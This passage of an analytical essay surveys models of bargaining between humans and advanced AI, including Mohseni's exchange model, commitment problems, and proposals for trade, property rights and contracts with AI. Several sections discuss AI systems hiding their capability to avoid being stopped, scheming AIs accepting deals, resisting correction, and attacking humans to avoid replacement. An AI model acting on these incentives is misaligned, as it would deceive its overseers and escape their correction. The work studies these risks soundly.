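This is the Nash bargaining solution with unequal bargaining power allowed. Each bracket is one party's gain over its disagreement point. When p is one half, the two gains have equal weight. As p approaches 1, nearly all the weight shifts to the AI's gain, and humans get little more than their disagreement point.

### What exchange can achieve

Suppose the AI does not care about humans at all, so α = 0. If it cooperates with them and leaves them a share of at least x̄, its output is κ(1 − x). If it keeps everything and manages without them, its output is κθ. It gains from cooperation only if

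κ(1 − x) > κθ, which means x < 1 − θ

The AI would therefore give humans at most 1 − θ, its dependence on them. Humans are better off than before AI only if their share x is greater than x_h. A share that suits both sides exists only if x_h and x̄ are both smaller than 1 − θ. This condition doesn't depend on the AI's capability, because greater capability increases what the AI gains from human help and what it produces without that help in the same proportion.

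Humans may also be able to do damage if bargaining fails. The AI's output without an agreement is then κ(θ − γ), and the same steps show that humans can do as well as before only if

x_h < (1 − θ) + γ

The AI's dependence on humans plus the damage humans can do to it must exceed the share humans need. If only the threat of damage keeps humans above their baseline, Mohseni doesn't count the relationship as a mutualism, because the AI would do better if humans did not exist.

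An example shows how the condition works (the arithmetic is not Mohseni's). If AI makes the resources humans hold 10 times as productive, humans need a share of 0.1 to be as well off as before. Assume that a share of 0.05 sustains human labour and, for now, that humans can do no damage.

| Independence | Largest share the AI would give | Human welfare at that share (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
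| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

Both sides can gain from exchange only while independence is below 0.9. At full independence, the AI would give nothing for human work, and humans would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of its output.

Mohseni assumes that this ability shrinks as AI grows more capable, because he measures the damage as a share of the AI's total output. If humans can destroy 50 units, they can destroy half the output of an AI that produces 100 units but only a twentieth of the output of one that produces 1,000, which in the example is no longer enough. But the damage from some threats would grow with the AI's output. If humans could cut the power to a third of all data centres, they could destroy about a third of the output however capable the agents inside were. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends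 on whether humans could keep that kind of control once AI systems, or their owners, wanted to remove it.

Even when a good agreement is possible, the parties may not reach it. In the same example with independence at 0.5, suppose humans would lose half their former welfare if bargaining failed. With equal bargaining power, the formula gives humans a share of about 0.18 and a welfare of 0.84. If the AI's bargaining power rises to 0.9, their share falls to about 0.08 and their welfare to 0.53, which is below the level before AI. As the AI's bargaining power approaches 1, their share falls toward the 0.05 needed to keep them working. The AI still needs humans as much as before, but it keeps most of the value of their cooperation.

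Mohseni finds the same thing on a path where AI triples human productivity while independence and the AI's bargaining power rise together. Humans fall below their baseline when independence reaches about a third, although a share that would benefit both sides exists until independence reaches two thirds. He also tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values. Such a share existed in 62% of them, but bargaining produced one in just 37% of them. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

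### How much an AI would have to care

Once an AI is fully independent and humans can do it no serious damage, only its care for them can keep them above the baseline. Mohseni derives a minimum for this. Giving humans the share x_h costs the AI κx_h of output, which has a weight of 1 − α in its payoff. In return, human welfare rises to b_H, which has a weight of α. The AI prefers sharing to keeping everything only if αb_H is greater than (1 − α)κx_h, so the alignment it needs is at least

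κx_h / (κx_h + b_H)

Humans would do no better by asking for a larger share, because each further unit is the same loss to the AI but adds less to human welfare than the one before. The minimum holds for any method of dividing the gains, not just Nash's.

In the example, where x_h is 0.1, the minimum at capability 10 is about 0.61, which means the AI would have to weight human welfare about 1.6 times as heavily as its own goal. At capability 1,000, the minimum is about 0.99, which raises the ratio to about 158. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would have to care slightly more, with minimums of about 0.73 and 0.996.

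The exact figures mean little, since they would change if someone measured human welfare from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1. Mohseni concludes from the formula only that, with any fixed units, the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows, if the share that humans need stays the same.

That share is 1/s, so it would fall if human productivity, s, rose. The product κx_h equals κ/s, the ratio of the AI's capability to human productivity. If both rise from 10 to 1,000, the ratio stays at 1 and the minimum stays at 0.61, but humans need only a thousandth of the resources, which an AI with a moderate amount of care would leave to them. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that it could continue indefinitely, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far. Growth would also not help people who faced an AI that didn't care about them at all. Keeping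 them would take few resources, but a fully independent AI would still lose a little output by doing so.

### Promises by a party that is growing stronger

AI systems are likely to need humans for some time. Until they don't, humans could stop further development, and an AI might offer them something to let it continue. Suppose that stopping would preserve an arrangement worth 60 to humans and 40 to the AI, while continuing would create 1,000 for them to divide. The AI could offer humans 100 and keep 900, which both would prefer. But once development is complete, humans can no longer stop the AI, and it has no reason to give them more than, say, 20. If humans foresee this, they will stop development now, leaving themselves with 60 instead of 100 and the AI with 40 instead of 900.

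A party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), an actor makes a commitment by binding itself to a course of action so that it either cannot back out or would be worse off if it did. The commitment is credible if others believe the actor will carry it out.

In Mohseni's two-period version, humans stop the AI after the first period if they expect the second agreement to be worse for them than the first. If the AI could commit to a future share, humans would stop it only when no agreement could make both sides better off. Very high alignment also prevents needless stops, but in his worked example moderate alignment makes them more common. Humans stop the AI needlessly in 65% of possible futures if it does not care about them at all, in 86% if its alignment is 0.8, and in none once its alignment reaches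 0.998. A moderately aligned AI treats humans well while it is weak, so they have more to lose when it becomes strong.

The same problem arises between states. A declining power may attack a rising one while it still can, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this reasoning to AI systems about as powerful as humans. He leaves out far stronger systems because the theory doesn't explain conflicts that one-sided, such as people stepping on ant-hills. He thinks an off switch would make bargaining harder, because an AI that accepted one would give up much of its power to enforce the rest of the agreement. States have similar trouble dividing high ground such as the Golan Heights, since whoever holds it has an advantage in the next dispute.

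Goldstein also reports the political scientist James Fearon's argument that gradual shifts in power may still leave room for bargaining. If capabilities rise slowly, the weaker side can adjust the terms step by step. Sudden jumps are more dangerous, so Goldstein recommends limiting increases in AI capability.

The problem could also arise between governments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to crush them. It concludes that this would be hard if the rivals were sure that the United States would gain such a lead and use it against them. If they were unsure of either, the United States would only need to reassure them enough to prevent an early attack.

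### The case for early agreements

Mohseni argues that the best time to bind an AI to future terms is while humans can still stop it. The agreement has to hold even if the AI later outthinks whoever enforces it. Its terms also reflect each side's bargaining power when it is made, so humans who wait will negotiate with less leverage.

Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, has considered such agreements in more detail. Its *Making deals with early schemers* is about AI systems that are misaligned enough to conspire against their developers but too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over. These systems might accept an offer because they have no better option. Their prospects would improve drastically once they could do all AI research themselves. A system strong enough to take over probably wouldn't want the deal at all, according to the paper's summary.

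An AI would also have reason to distrust humans. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that AI systems have difficulty judging whether a promise is honest, because humans control so much of their situation. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, without relying on long-term promises. Such deals could help an AI trust humans, but they would not solve Mohseni's problem, because they don't assure humans about what an AI will do years later, when it no longer depends on them.

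Many people, however, think humanity should put off lasting agreements until it knows more about the world after a rapid advance in AI. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues in response that some beneficial deals are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out. For example, two countries that might each fall behind could agree to share the gains, but once one country was ahead, it would have no reason to agree. Early agreements have a political drawback too, because they bind later voters as well as later AI systems. The technology that makes them binding can also do harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that AI systems could use irrevocable commitments for extortion.

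### When an AI hides its capability

To stop development in time, humans have to know how capable an AI has become. Mohseni shows why they might not learn this from testing. If humans would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI does better by appearing weaker, as long as it values being allowed to continue, loses little by hiding its capability, and is unlikely to be caught. In the model, this holds for both aligned and misaligned systems, because an aligned one would also lose its chance to act on its goals. A reassuring test result is therefore poor evidence that an AI is weak, and evidence that an AI hid its capability would not show that it was misaligned.

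The result depends on highly capable systems being rare enough for humans to act on a reassuring test, and on AI systems losing little by hiding their capabilities. If training gave them a strong aversion to deceiving people, the model would treat that as a loss from hiding, and a large enough loss would undo the result. Mohseni advises against deciding whether to stop an AI based on capability alone, because that gives every capable system a reason to hide what it can do.

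### Would AI systems always want more?

The claim that AI would need almost perfect alignment depends on Mohseni's premise of insatiable goals, which holds that as an AI grows more capable, extra resources become worth ever more to it relative to their worth to humans. When he removed this premise from his calculations, the median required alignment fell from 0.98 to 0.51 in cases where independence, the AI's bargaining power and humans' losses from conflict were all high. The condition for successful exchange did not change.

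Some support for the premise comes from an older idea, instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and continued existence are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals may all pursue them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in this, but also finds that it's often impossible to say which of two options, such as a fortune or a seat in parliament, gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. Mohseni's result is also most worrying when applied to these agents.

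Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He agrees that power would help with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it however much that harms others. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In Mohseni's model, this is mainly a point about α, because honest people and robbers can both use more money but differ in how much weight they give to the people who would lose it.

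Thorstad also doubts that training will produce AI systems with so little concern for people. The best-known examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal are simple game-playing programs, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. When he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours for research. This shows that the model could recognise a bad interpretation of its instructions, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do over a long task with real opportunities to gain power. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments do not establish that AI systems would seek catastrophic amounts of power.

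Some goals might be easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares them to hunger. An AI that wants something easy to provide, such as a high score in training, is dangerous mainly if getting around its developers is the best way to get it, and the developers could simply provide it. But an AI could have several goals at once, and *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that one open-ended preference is enough to make a whole set of preferences insatiable. Mohseni's formula supports this, though the effect may appear only at high capability. If only a thousandth of the AI's goal were open-ended and the rest were already satisfied, the minimum alignment in the earlier example would be just 0.14 at capability 1,000, but 0.99 again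 at capability one million.

An AI that doesn't need humans might also leave them alone. If it could get everything it wanted without reducing what people have, δ would be zero and humans would keep their baseline even without an agreement. Mohseni accepts this but points out that an AI could make people poorer without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Property rights or trade might limit this damage.

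### Will AI stop needing people?

Mohseni assumes that independence will rise but does not derive this from the model. He allows that new tasks for humans might keep appearing, in which case AI would continue to depend on them. In Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposes asking whether AI systems, with their chips, power plants and robots, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. She calls AI systems that could do this a self-sufficient AI population. Today's systems clearly lack the necessary abilities, but in January 2026 she thought such a population was more likely than not within ten years.

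Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, disagree by decades about when AI will no longer need humans. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks it may never happen. He expects human hands to remain better at delicate work for a long time, and robots to need too many repairs to replace people cheaply. He once reported on small robots that delivered lunches along pavements and seemed to work well, but six years later they were still not common. Chip factories also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if all their employees disappeared, other people might need decades to restart them, even with the machines and textbooks.

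Cotra replies that weak software probably limits robots more than weak hardware does, and that software is improving quickly. Companies could train AI systems on factory work because automating it would be profitable, and capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error. A system far more intelligent than people might also find a way to build useful machines without humanoid robots. Neither Lee nor Cotra can point to a direct precedent. Lee's examples show that physical automation has often been slow, but human engineers did most of that work, and Cotra's forecast assumes much more capable AI.

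An AI population could also be self-sufficient without being fully independent. It might survive without people but lose half its output, and its independence would then be only 0.5. So people could keep some leverage after the date Cotra forecasts, but the AI's bargaining power might also leave them worse off well before that date.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about how many people an almost independent AI population would need. Lee imagines AI running a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do the physical tasks it gives them. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, many in places such as remote mines. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough. Even on Lee's estimate, AI would not need most of the world's population, and the workers it did need might be as easy to replace as foreign workers in the Gulf states.

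### One party or many

Companies compete, and their AI agents could too, so Mohseni also considers a case in which several AI systems, rather than one, bid to work with the human population. A system that wins has an output of κ(1 − x), and one that loses has an output of κθ. Each is willing to raise its offer, x, until the two outputs are equal, at x = 1 − θ. Competition therefore lets humans keep the full value of their cooperation. In the earlier example, it would raise their share to 0.5 at an independence of 0.5. But at an independence of 0.95, they would get only 0.05, however many systems were bidding. Competition may also affect humans by changing which AI systems spread.

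A bargaining model can treat many AI systems as one party even if they don't share a single mind or a formal government. Goldstein thinks AI systems could coordinate through online votes, shared funds and penalties for those that don't cooperate. Even poorly coordinated systems could fight a guerrilla war against a weak state. Copies of one model, or systems run by one company, might also bargain together without having to agree on anything. Treating AI systems as one party is therefore a reasonable simplification for studying when exchange stops working, but a poor one for predicting how the gains are divided before then.

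Treating humans as one party is at least as doubtful. They might disagree about whether to stop an AI, and a few of them might control something it needs while everyone else has nothing to offer.

### Being able to correct AI

The main model measures human welfare by resources, so a population could count as better off than before AI even if it had no say in how its rulers or their AI systems used their power. Mohseni addresses this in an extension where humans also value control, meaning the ability to correct the AI.

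Let c be the weight that humans give to control, as opposed to consumption. Let ρ (rho) be the probability that they would use full control to correct the AI and so keep it from achieving its goal. Let ḡ be the value of that goal to the AI, which here cannot exceed 1 however capable it becomes. Giving humans control costs the AI (1 − α)ρḡ and gains it αc, because it cares to some degree about what they value. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it will accept correction only if

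α ≥ ρḡ / (ρḡ + c)

If humans value control and consumption equally (c = 0.5) and ḡ is 1, the AI needs an alignment of about 0.17 when the probability of correction is 0.1, and about 0.64 when that probability is 0.9. These figures are again illustrative and not Mohseni's. The required alignment rises with the quality of oversight, because people who would often correct an AI are a greater obstacle to its goal, but it does not rise with the AI's capability.

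This result weakens the most comforting reply to the rest of the model, which is that an AI with modest goals might find it easy to provide everyone with food, housing and medicine. Such an AI would still have a reason to resist correction, since correction could stop it from achieving even a modest goal. Its generosity therefore wouldn't give people political influence. The same is true if the second party is a president or a company with obedient agents.

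The extension assumes that no amount of extra consumption could make up for losing all control. That is plausible for people who value self-government highly, but it determines much of the model's outcome. If the model instead represented people who would gladly give up their votes for great wealth, they could count as better off after losing all control.

The model also assumes that humanity had full control before AI. This may be true of the species, but most people have never been able to correct a decision that their rulers wanted to keep. Because the model treats humans as one party, it cannot distinguish a world in which voters can correct AI systems from one in which only a dictator can.

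## Whether trade, property and law would protect humans

In the bargaining model, exchange stops protecting people once AI no longer depends on them. Several economists and legal scholars think that this point will come later than it seems, or that people could still live well after it. Some expect humans and AI to keep trading. Others hope that property rights or contracts will protect people, or that the AI will have no reason to attack. Most of these arguments concern people's safety and income more than their political influence.

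### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, republished with clarifications in 2026) that most people could still have well-paid jobs even if AI one day does every task better than any person. His reason is comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work for which its opportunity cost is lowest. Opportunity cost is the value of the best other thing the producer could have done.

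In Smith's example, one unit of computing power can run an AI doctor for an hour-long appointment worth $1,000. A human doctor provides $200 worth of care in an hour. The same unit of computing power could instead do electrical engineering worth $2,000.

| Use of one hour | Total value |
|---|---|
| The AI sees patients and the human doctor has no work | $1,000 |
| The AI does engineering and the human doctor has no work | $2,000 |
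| The AI does engineering and the human doctor sees patients | $2,200 |

The human doctor keeps her job even though the AI is five times better at it. Readers told Smith that computing power would become too cheap for this to matter. He replied that a richer society would also find more valuable uses for computing power, so the opportunity cost of using AI for ordinary work would keep rising. His argument requires only that something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people.

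Comparative advantage determines who does which work, but it doesn't guarantee good pay. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo studies an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. Wages there approach the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker. In Smith's example, the human doctor does a fifth as much medical work as one unit of computing power. If engineering paid only $500 per unit, owners would move computing power into medicine until it earned $500 there too, and the human doctor would earn $100. If computing power became more valuable, her pay would rise with it.

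Restrepo also finds that workers' share of national income approaches zero as computing power grows. To see why, suppose that one unit of computing power could replace the entire human workforce. People would produce half of all output when the world had one unit, 1% when it had 99, and 0.1% when it had 999. Their wages need not have fallen, but a strike by every worker on Earth would then reduce output by only 0.1%, so people would have lost nearly all the leverage that came with their work.

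Some jobs might survive because nobody needs to automate them. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which would hold back growth if it went undone, from supplementary work, which would not. In his account, computing power takes over all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks this could include much of what people do today. People in such jobs could make a living, but if they stopped working, few rulers would change a policy in response.

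The path to that economy could be uneven. Smith discusses a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which people move into fewer and fewer tasks as machines take over the rest. Human work remains an important complement to machines until they take over the last task, when wages collapse, though not to zero. Workers with the remaining skills might therefore have considerable leverage shortly before the collapse.

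### The energy exception

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers fell steeply once motor vehicles made better use of the city land and human care that horses required. Smith exempts energy from his own argument, because people need energy to live but don't need AI chips. If owners could turn more energy into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until many people could no longer afford fuel or food. Smith compares this to the Colorado River, where farms use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short.

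He thinks chips are more likely than energy to be the limit, because chip factories have become far more expensive while energy prices have changed little. Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, make the same distinction in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could put its computing power to better use. An AI short of energy would do that work itself, since it would use less energy than the people it replaced. They add that a very capable AI might solve an energy shortage, for instance by building fusion reactors. But it might prefer to take the energy that people use, which could be quicker.

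Smith wants laws that stop data centres from taking too much energy and land, and he expects most governments to limit or tax AI before they let people starve. So in the case that worries him most, people's incomes depend on their political influence. Comparative advantage can't give people that influence if workers produce only 0.1% of output.

### When a stronger party prefers to trade

The argument from comparative advantage depends on the AI, or its owner, paying for what it takes. A much stronger party could take it without paying. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) asks when such a party would choose not to seize what it wants. The AI in his model gives no weight to human welfare and aims to make as many paperclips as possible, which requires zinc that humans own. He weakens the humans' position over four games.

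Thompson ranks the payoffs but gives no figures. The numbers below are an illustration that keeps his rankings.

| Situation | Payoffs to the AI | Payoffs to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans can punish theft | Unpunished theft 10, trade 6, punished theft −5 | Trade 5, punishing a theft −2, letting it pass −8 |
| Humans can move to a rival AI | Theft 10, skimming 6, what is left after people flee 2, trade 1 | Trade 5, skimming −3, life under the rival −4, total theft −8 |
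| One AI rules and nobody can leave | Theft 10, taxation 6, what is left once people produce less 2, trade 1 | Trade 5, taxation −3, total theft −8 |
| The AI has one chance to take what humans have | Theft of a surplus 10, trade 6, ignoring humans 3, theft from people with no surplus 1 | Trade 5, being ignored with a surplus 4, being ignored without one 1, theft without a surplus −1, theft of a surplus −8 |

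Humans who can punish theft will do so if they would lose less from punishing it than from the theft itself. Here they would lose 2 from punishing and 8 from the theft, so the AI expects punishment and trades instead. If they would lose 9 from punishing, they would not punish the theft, and the AI would steal.

In the second game, the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but people can take their work to the territory of an equally strong rival. If the AI steals everything, it gets 10 once and 2 in every later period. If it skims, taking little enough that people stay, it gets 6 in every period. Let w be the weight it gives to a payoff one period away, compared with the same payoff now. It prefers skimming if

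w ≥ (10 − 6) / (10 − 2) = 0.5

An AI that values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's will leave people enough to make them stay. It never trades with them, because it gets more by taking a share of what they produce.

The same calculation applies when one AI rules everyone. People can't flee, but those who have lost everything have little reason to keep producing, so a patient ruler taxes them rather than taking everything. Thompson takes this from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting claim on a population's output benefits when that population prospers. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. It might commit to a fixed tax schedule, or to due process before it takes anything, since people produce more when they expect to keep some of the output.

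In the fourth game, the ruler no longer has a lasting stake. Thompson borrows the solution from Peter Leeson's study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only what they need for themselves, which leaves the AI almost nothing to steal. If it wants more, it has to pay in advance. It will do so if w × 6 is at least 3, which again means w must be at least 0.5. If it is less patient, it ignores people, and they live at subsistence level.

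Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once:

- Humans cannot credibly punish the AI.
- They cannot move elsewhere.
- The AI is too short-sighted to care about their future output.

He therefore warns against a proposal to make AI systems safer by training them to care only about the near future. Such systems might have less reason to seek power, but a powerful one would also have less reason to refrain from robbing people.

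The games differ in how much political influence they leave humans. The first assumes that humans have influence, because they run a government that can enforce its decisions against AI. When people can move to a rival ruler, they have some influence because a ruler who fears losing them has to consider what they want, but this depends on the rivals staying separate. Under a single AI, humans have no moves. Any limits on the AI's power would be ones it chose in order to raise revenue, and it could later drop them. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery and predicts that a patient AI would give its slaves food, health care and education if that made them more productive. Humans could therefore avoid his worst outcome and still have no rights.

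Trade on credit gives people more bargaining power because they can withhold their work. In principle, they could demand a say in government as well as money in return for it. But Thompson treats humanity as one player, whereas in practice an AI could buy from people who asked only for money.

### If human output is worth nothing

Thompson's last three games assume that the AI wants what people will produce later. He justifies this with comparative advantage, arguing that an AI might have better uses for its processing power than mining zinc. His result therefore has the same exceptions as Smith's.

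Suppose robots mine all the zinc and the AI wants only the land on which people live. If taking the land is worth 10 and taxing its inhabitants brings in nothing, the AI takes the land no matter how patient it is. Its rivals would have no reason to compete for the people it drove out. In this case, humans' inability to punish the AI is enough to produce the worst outcome, which is Mohseni's exchange result in another form. Patience could even hurt people, because an AI that plans far ahead has more reason to make the one-time investment in machines to replace them.

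Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI only briefly. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from people but might harm them as a side effect, for example through pollution. People could then pay it to stop, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to offer. However, this would not work if people owned nothing the AI wanted.

Mohseni cites Matthew Barnett for the more hopeful view that an AI which no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Many of the worst rulers in history wanted something from their victims, usually labour or land. An AI with better workers has no need to enslave people, and if it can also get energy and minerals from deserts or space, it may lose less by leaving people alone than by fighting a war in which they could damage its equipment.

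This is a good reason to doubt that a self-sufficient AI would set out to exploit people, but a weaker reason to think they would be safe, since an AI could still outbid them for land. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which solar panels and other infrastructure for machines earn more than crops. Owners convert the farmland, food runs short, and most people starve, although nobody intended it. The scenario is invented and gives no evidence of how likely this is, but it shows that Barnett's argument depends on the AI finding what it wants somewhere other than where people live.

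Barnett's argument also has an awkward implication for political influence. In the bargaining model, even an AI with modest goals has a reason to resist correction, so being harmless protects people only if they can no longer correct the AI.

### Living on property

The economist Robin Hanson proposes a form of protection that doesn't require people to be useful. He argued in 2009 that a law all parties accept matters most, and Mohseni reports that Hanson expects people to be able to live on retirement income from what they own. Someone who retires to Spain needs the courts there to protect her flat and savings, but she doesn't need the Spanish to share her religion or want her labour.

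Small savings might be enough to live on. Smith mentions that AI could make the economy grow by 10% or 20% a year. At 20%, a $10,000 investment that kept pace with the economy would be worth about $383,000 after two decades. People with no savings would need help from the state, which a very rich society could afford, but whether to provide it would be a political decision.

AI systems, or the people who command them, would also need a reason to respect human property. The most plausible reason is that they would want property law among themselves. Traders need to know who owns a data centre and whether a buyer will pay. If courts let the strong rob one group of owners, other owners might fear being next.

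The historical evidence for this reasoning is mixed. In 1832 the United States Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and in 1838 soldiers forced most of the Cherokee to move west. Settlers kept buying and selling land among themselves under ordinary property law. They could tell whose property was secure, and the Cherokee had neither votes nor an army strong enough to enforce the ruling.

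Wealth can also attract danger. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and used the property it seized to find more victims. The seizures continued even though they damaged Portugal's trade and made foreign merchants reluctant to do business there. Salib and Goldstein use the case to explain why AI systems would need legal protection from humans, but it applies equally to rich humans who depend on a stronger party's restraint.

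### Contracts with AI systems

Most of these arguments ask AI to respect human rights. Salib and Goldstein propose that humans should also give rights to AI. At present an AI system is its developer's property. If a company finds that a system shares only 40% of its goals, it will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist, and humans who foresee the resistance have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with these payoffs, with the human payoff first:

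| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein want to make many small bargains between humans and AI systems enforceable. A treaty against attacking wouldn't solve the problem, because after a successful attack there would be no court to sue in. They would instead give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property, and sue anyone who damages them or their property. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. Both sides would gain a little from each exchange, and a cheated party could go to court.

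In Salib and Goldstein's example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 exchanges are worth more than the 5,000 that a successful surprise attack would bring. This comparison counts later gains at full value, but most agents value them less than immediate ones. They suggest that accounting for this would only require more exchanges, but sometimes no number of exchanges would be enough. If each exchange is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, their total value has an upper limit, which exceeds 5,000 only if that fraction is above 99.94%. Parties who trade every minute could easily meet that condition, but parties who trade once a year would have to value next year's gains almost as much as immediate ones.

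Even when trade is worth more than attack, a side that expects an attack should still strike first. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help here too, because granting the rights would signal that humans intend to cooperate. They also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence, and in an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these conflicts could remove the other with almost no losses, so the evidence applies best to AI systems that have something to fear from humans.

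Salib and Goldstein accept this limit. They designed their proposal for AI systems that humans can't reliably control but that would still lose a lot in a war. Granting or withholding rights would make no difference to systems that could defeat humanity with little loss to themselves and had no use for human work. They argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful to do this, since it would have to win before people could destroy anything valuable. To delay that point, they would forbid AI systems to invest in weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight. They also suggest a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI took over. This would give people leverage whether or not AI had rights.

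The proposal is mainly about safety and wealth. It might preserve people's political influence for a time by preventing a war they would lose, but a contract for a vaccine, for example, doesn't give people a say in how they are governed. The proposal also doesn't help much if the danger comes from people who command obedient AI, because such systems have no goals of their own to bargain for.

### Who enforces the law

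A right protects people only if somebody can make a stronger party respect it. Today, when a company refuses to pay a debt, a judge can order officials to seize its assets, and the company isn't strong enough to defeat the state. If agents staff the courts and the police, or if the debtor is stronger than the state, people can't rely on this kind of enforcement to protect their legal rights.

Humans might keep enough control to enforce the law themselves, for instance because they can still cut off a data centre's power. The law would then help them use that leverage to protect their influence as well as their property, but much of the protection would come from their control of the power supply.

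Developers could also train agents to obey the law, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have proposed. Such agents could preserve humans' political influence if the law required them to respect election results and limits on those in power. But this protection would come from how the agents are trained, which is a form of alignment. Hanson's shared law cannot replace alignment if its enforcers must be aligned with it.

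If humans can't control the agents and the agents aren't law-abiding, the stronger party will enforce the law only while it benefits from doing so. Salib and Goldstein reply to a similar doubt by pointing out that law affects behaviour even when it is imperfectly enforced. A judge is unlikely to ignore a statute just because she thinks another rule would be wiser, and company managers and police officers also follow rules they didn't choose. This is true of institutions run by people, but agents might behave differently.

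Property also depends on whoever writes the law, because legislators can legally ruin an owner by taxing her assets or restricting what she may do with her land. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies and immigrants without votes can usually enforce their contracts, and that few governments tax them so heavily as to make those rights worthless. But they attribute this to the host country's gains from trading with these groups. People in an AI-run economy might have the same legal position without bringing those gains, in which case their property would be safe only as long as legislators were well disposed towards them.

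### Votes for agents that can be copied

If AI systems can own property and sue, they or their supporters may also ask for the vote. Salib and Goldstein see an argument for granting it, because a human government could tax AI systems so heavily that their other rights became worthless. They reach no clear answer on votes using their model, but they reject a right to reproduce, citing work by Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how quickly digital minds could multiply.

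Such rapid growth makes equal votes for AI systems dangerous to human voters. About 155 million people voted in the 2024 American presidential election. If one million agents could also vote, and their number grew 25-fold a year, the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider possible for the whole AI population, they would outnumber those human voters within two years.

| Time | Human votes | Agent votes | Agents' share |
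|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 155 million | 1 million | 0.6% |
| After one year | 155 million | 25 million | 14% |
| After two years | 155 million | 625 million | 80% |

Agents would have a majority after about 19 months. The developer would then control the election if the agents voted as it wished, or the agents would control it themselves if they had their own goals. Either could happen without anyone cancelling an election or taking away any person's vote.

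Limiting the growth of the AI population would not be enough, because the number of agents depends on how their owner uses the chips. On Li and Bye's figures, an owner who switched from a top model to a cheaper one before an election could have more than ten times as many voters. Giving each model one vote instead would encourage developers to release thousands of slightly different models. One person, one vote works partly because nobody can quickly create new adult citizens before an election.

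A country could give AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue without letting them vote. Companies already have these rights and cannot vote in national elections, and courts enforce the contracts of immigrants who have no vote. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, legislatures instead grant robots rights equal to those of people, and humans become a minority of voters and can no longer protect their farmland.

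Even if only humans could vote, AI systems could use their property to influence politics. American companies can't vote, but since a 2010 Supreme Court decision they have been able to spend unlimited amounts on independent election advertising. AI systems that earned money, and the people who owned those systems, could fund campaigns, hire lobbyists or buy newspapers. Salib and Goldstein suggest banning AI systems from investing in political influence and taking away the rights of any that do. Human politicians would have to pass that ban and keep it in force while the richest participants in the economy had strong reasons to want it repealed.

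## Whether many AI systems would keep one another in check

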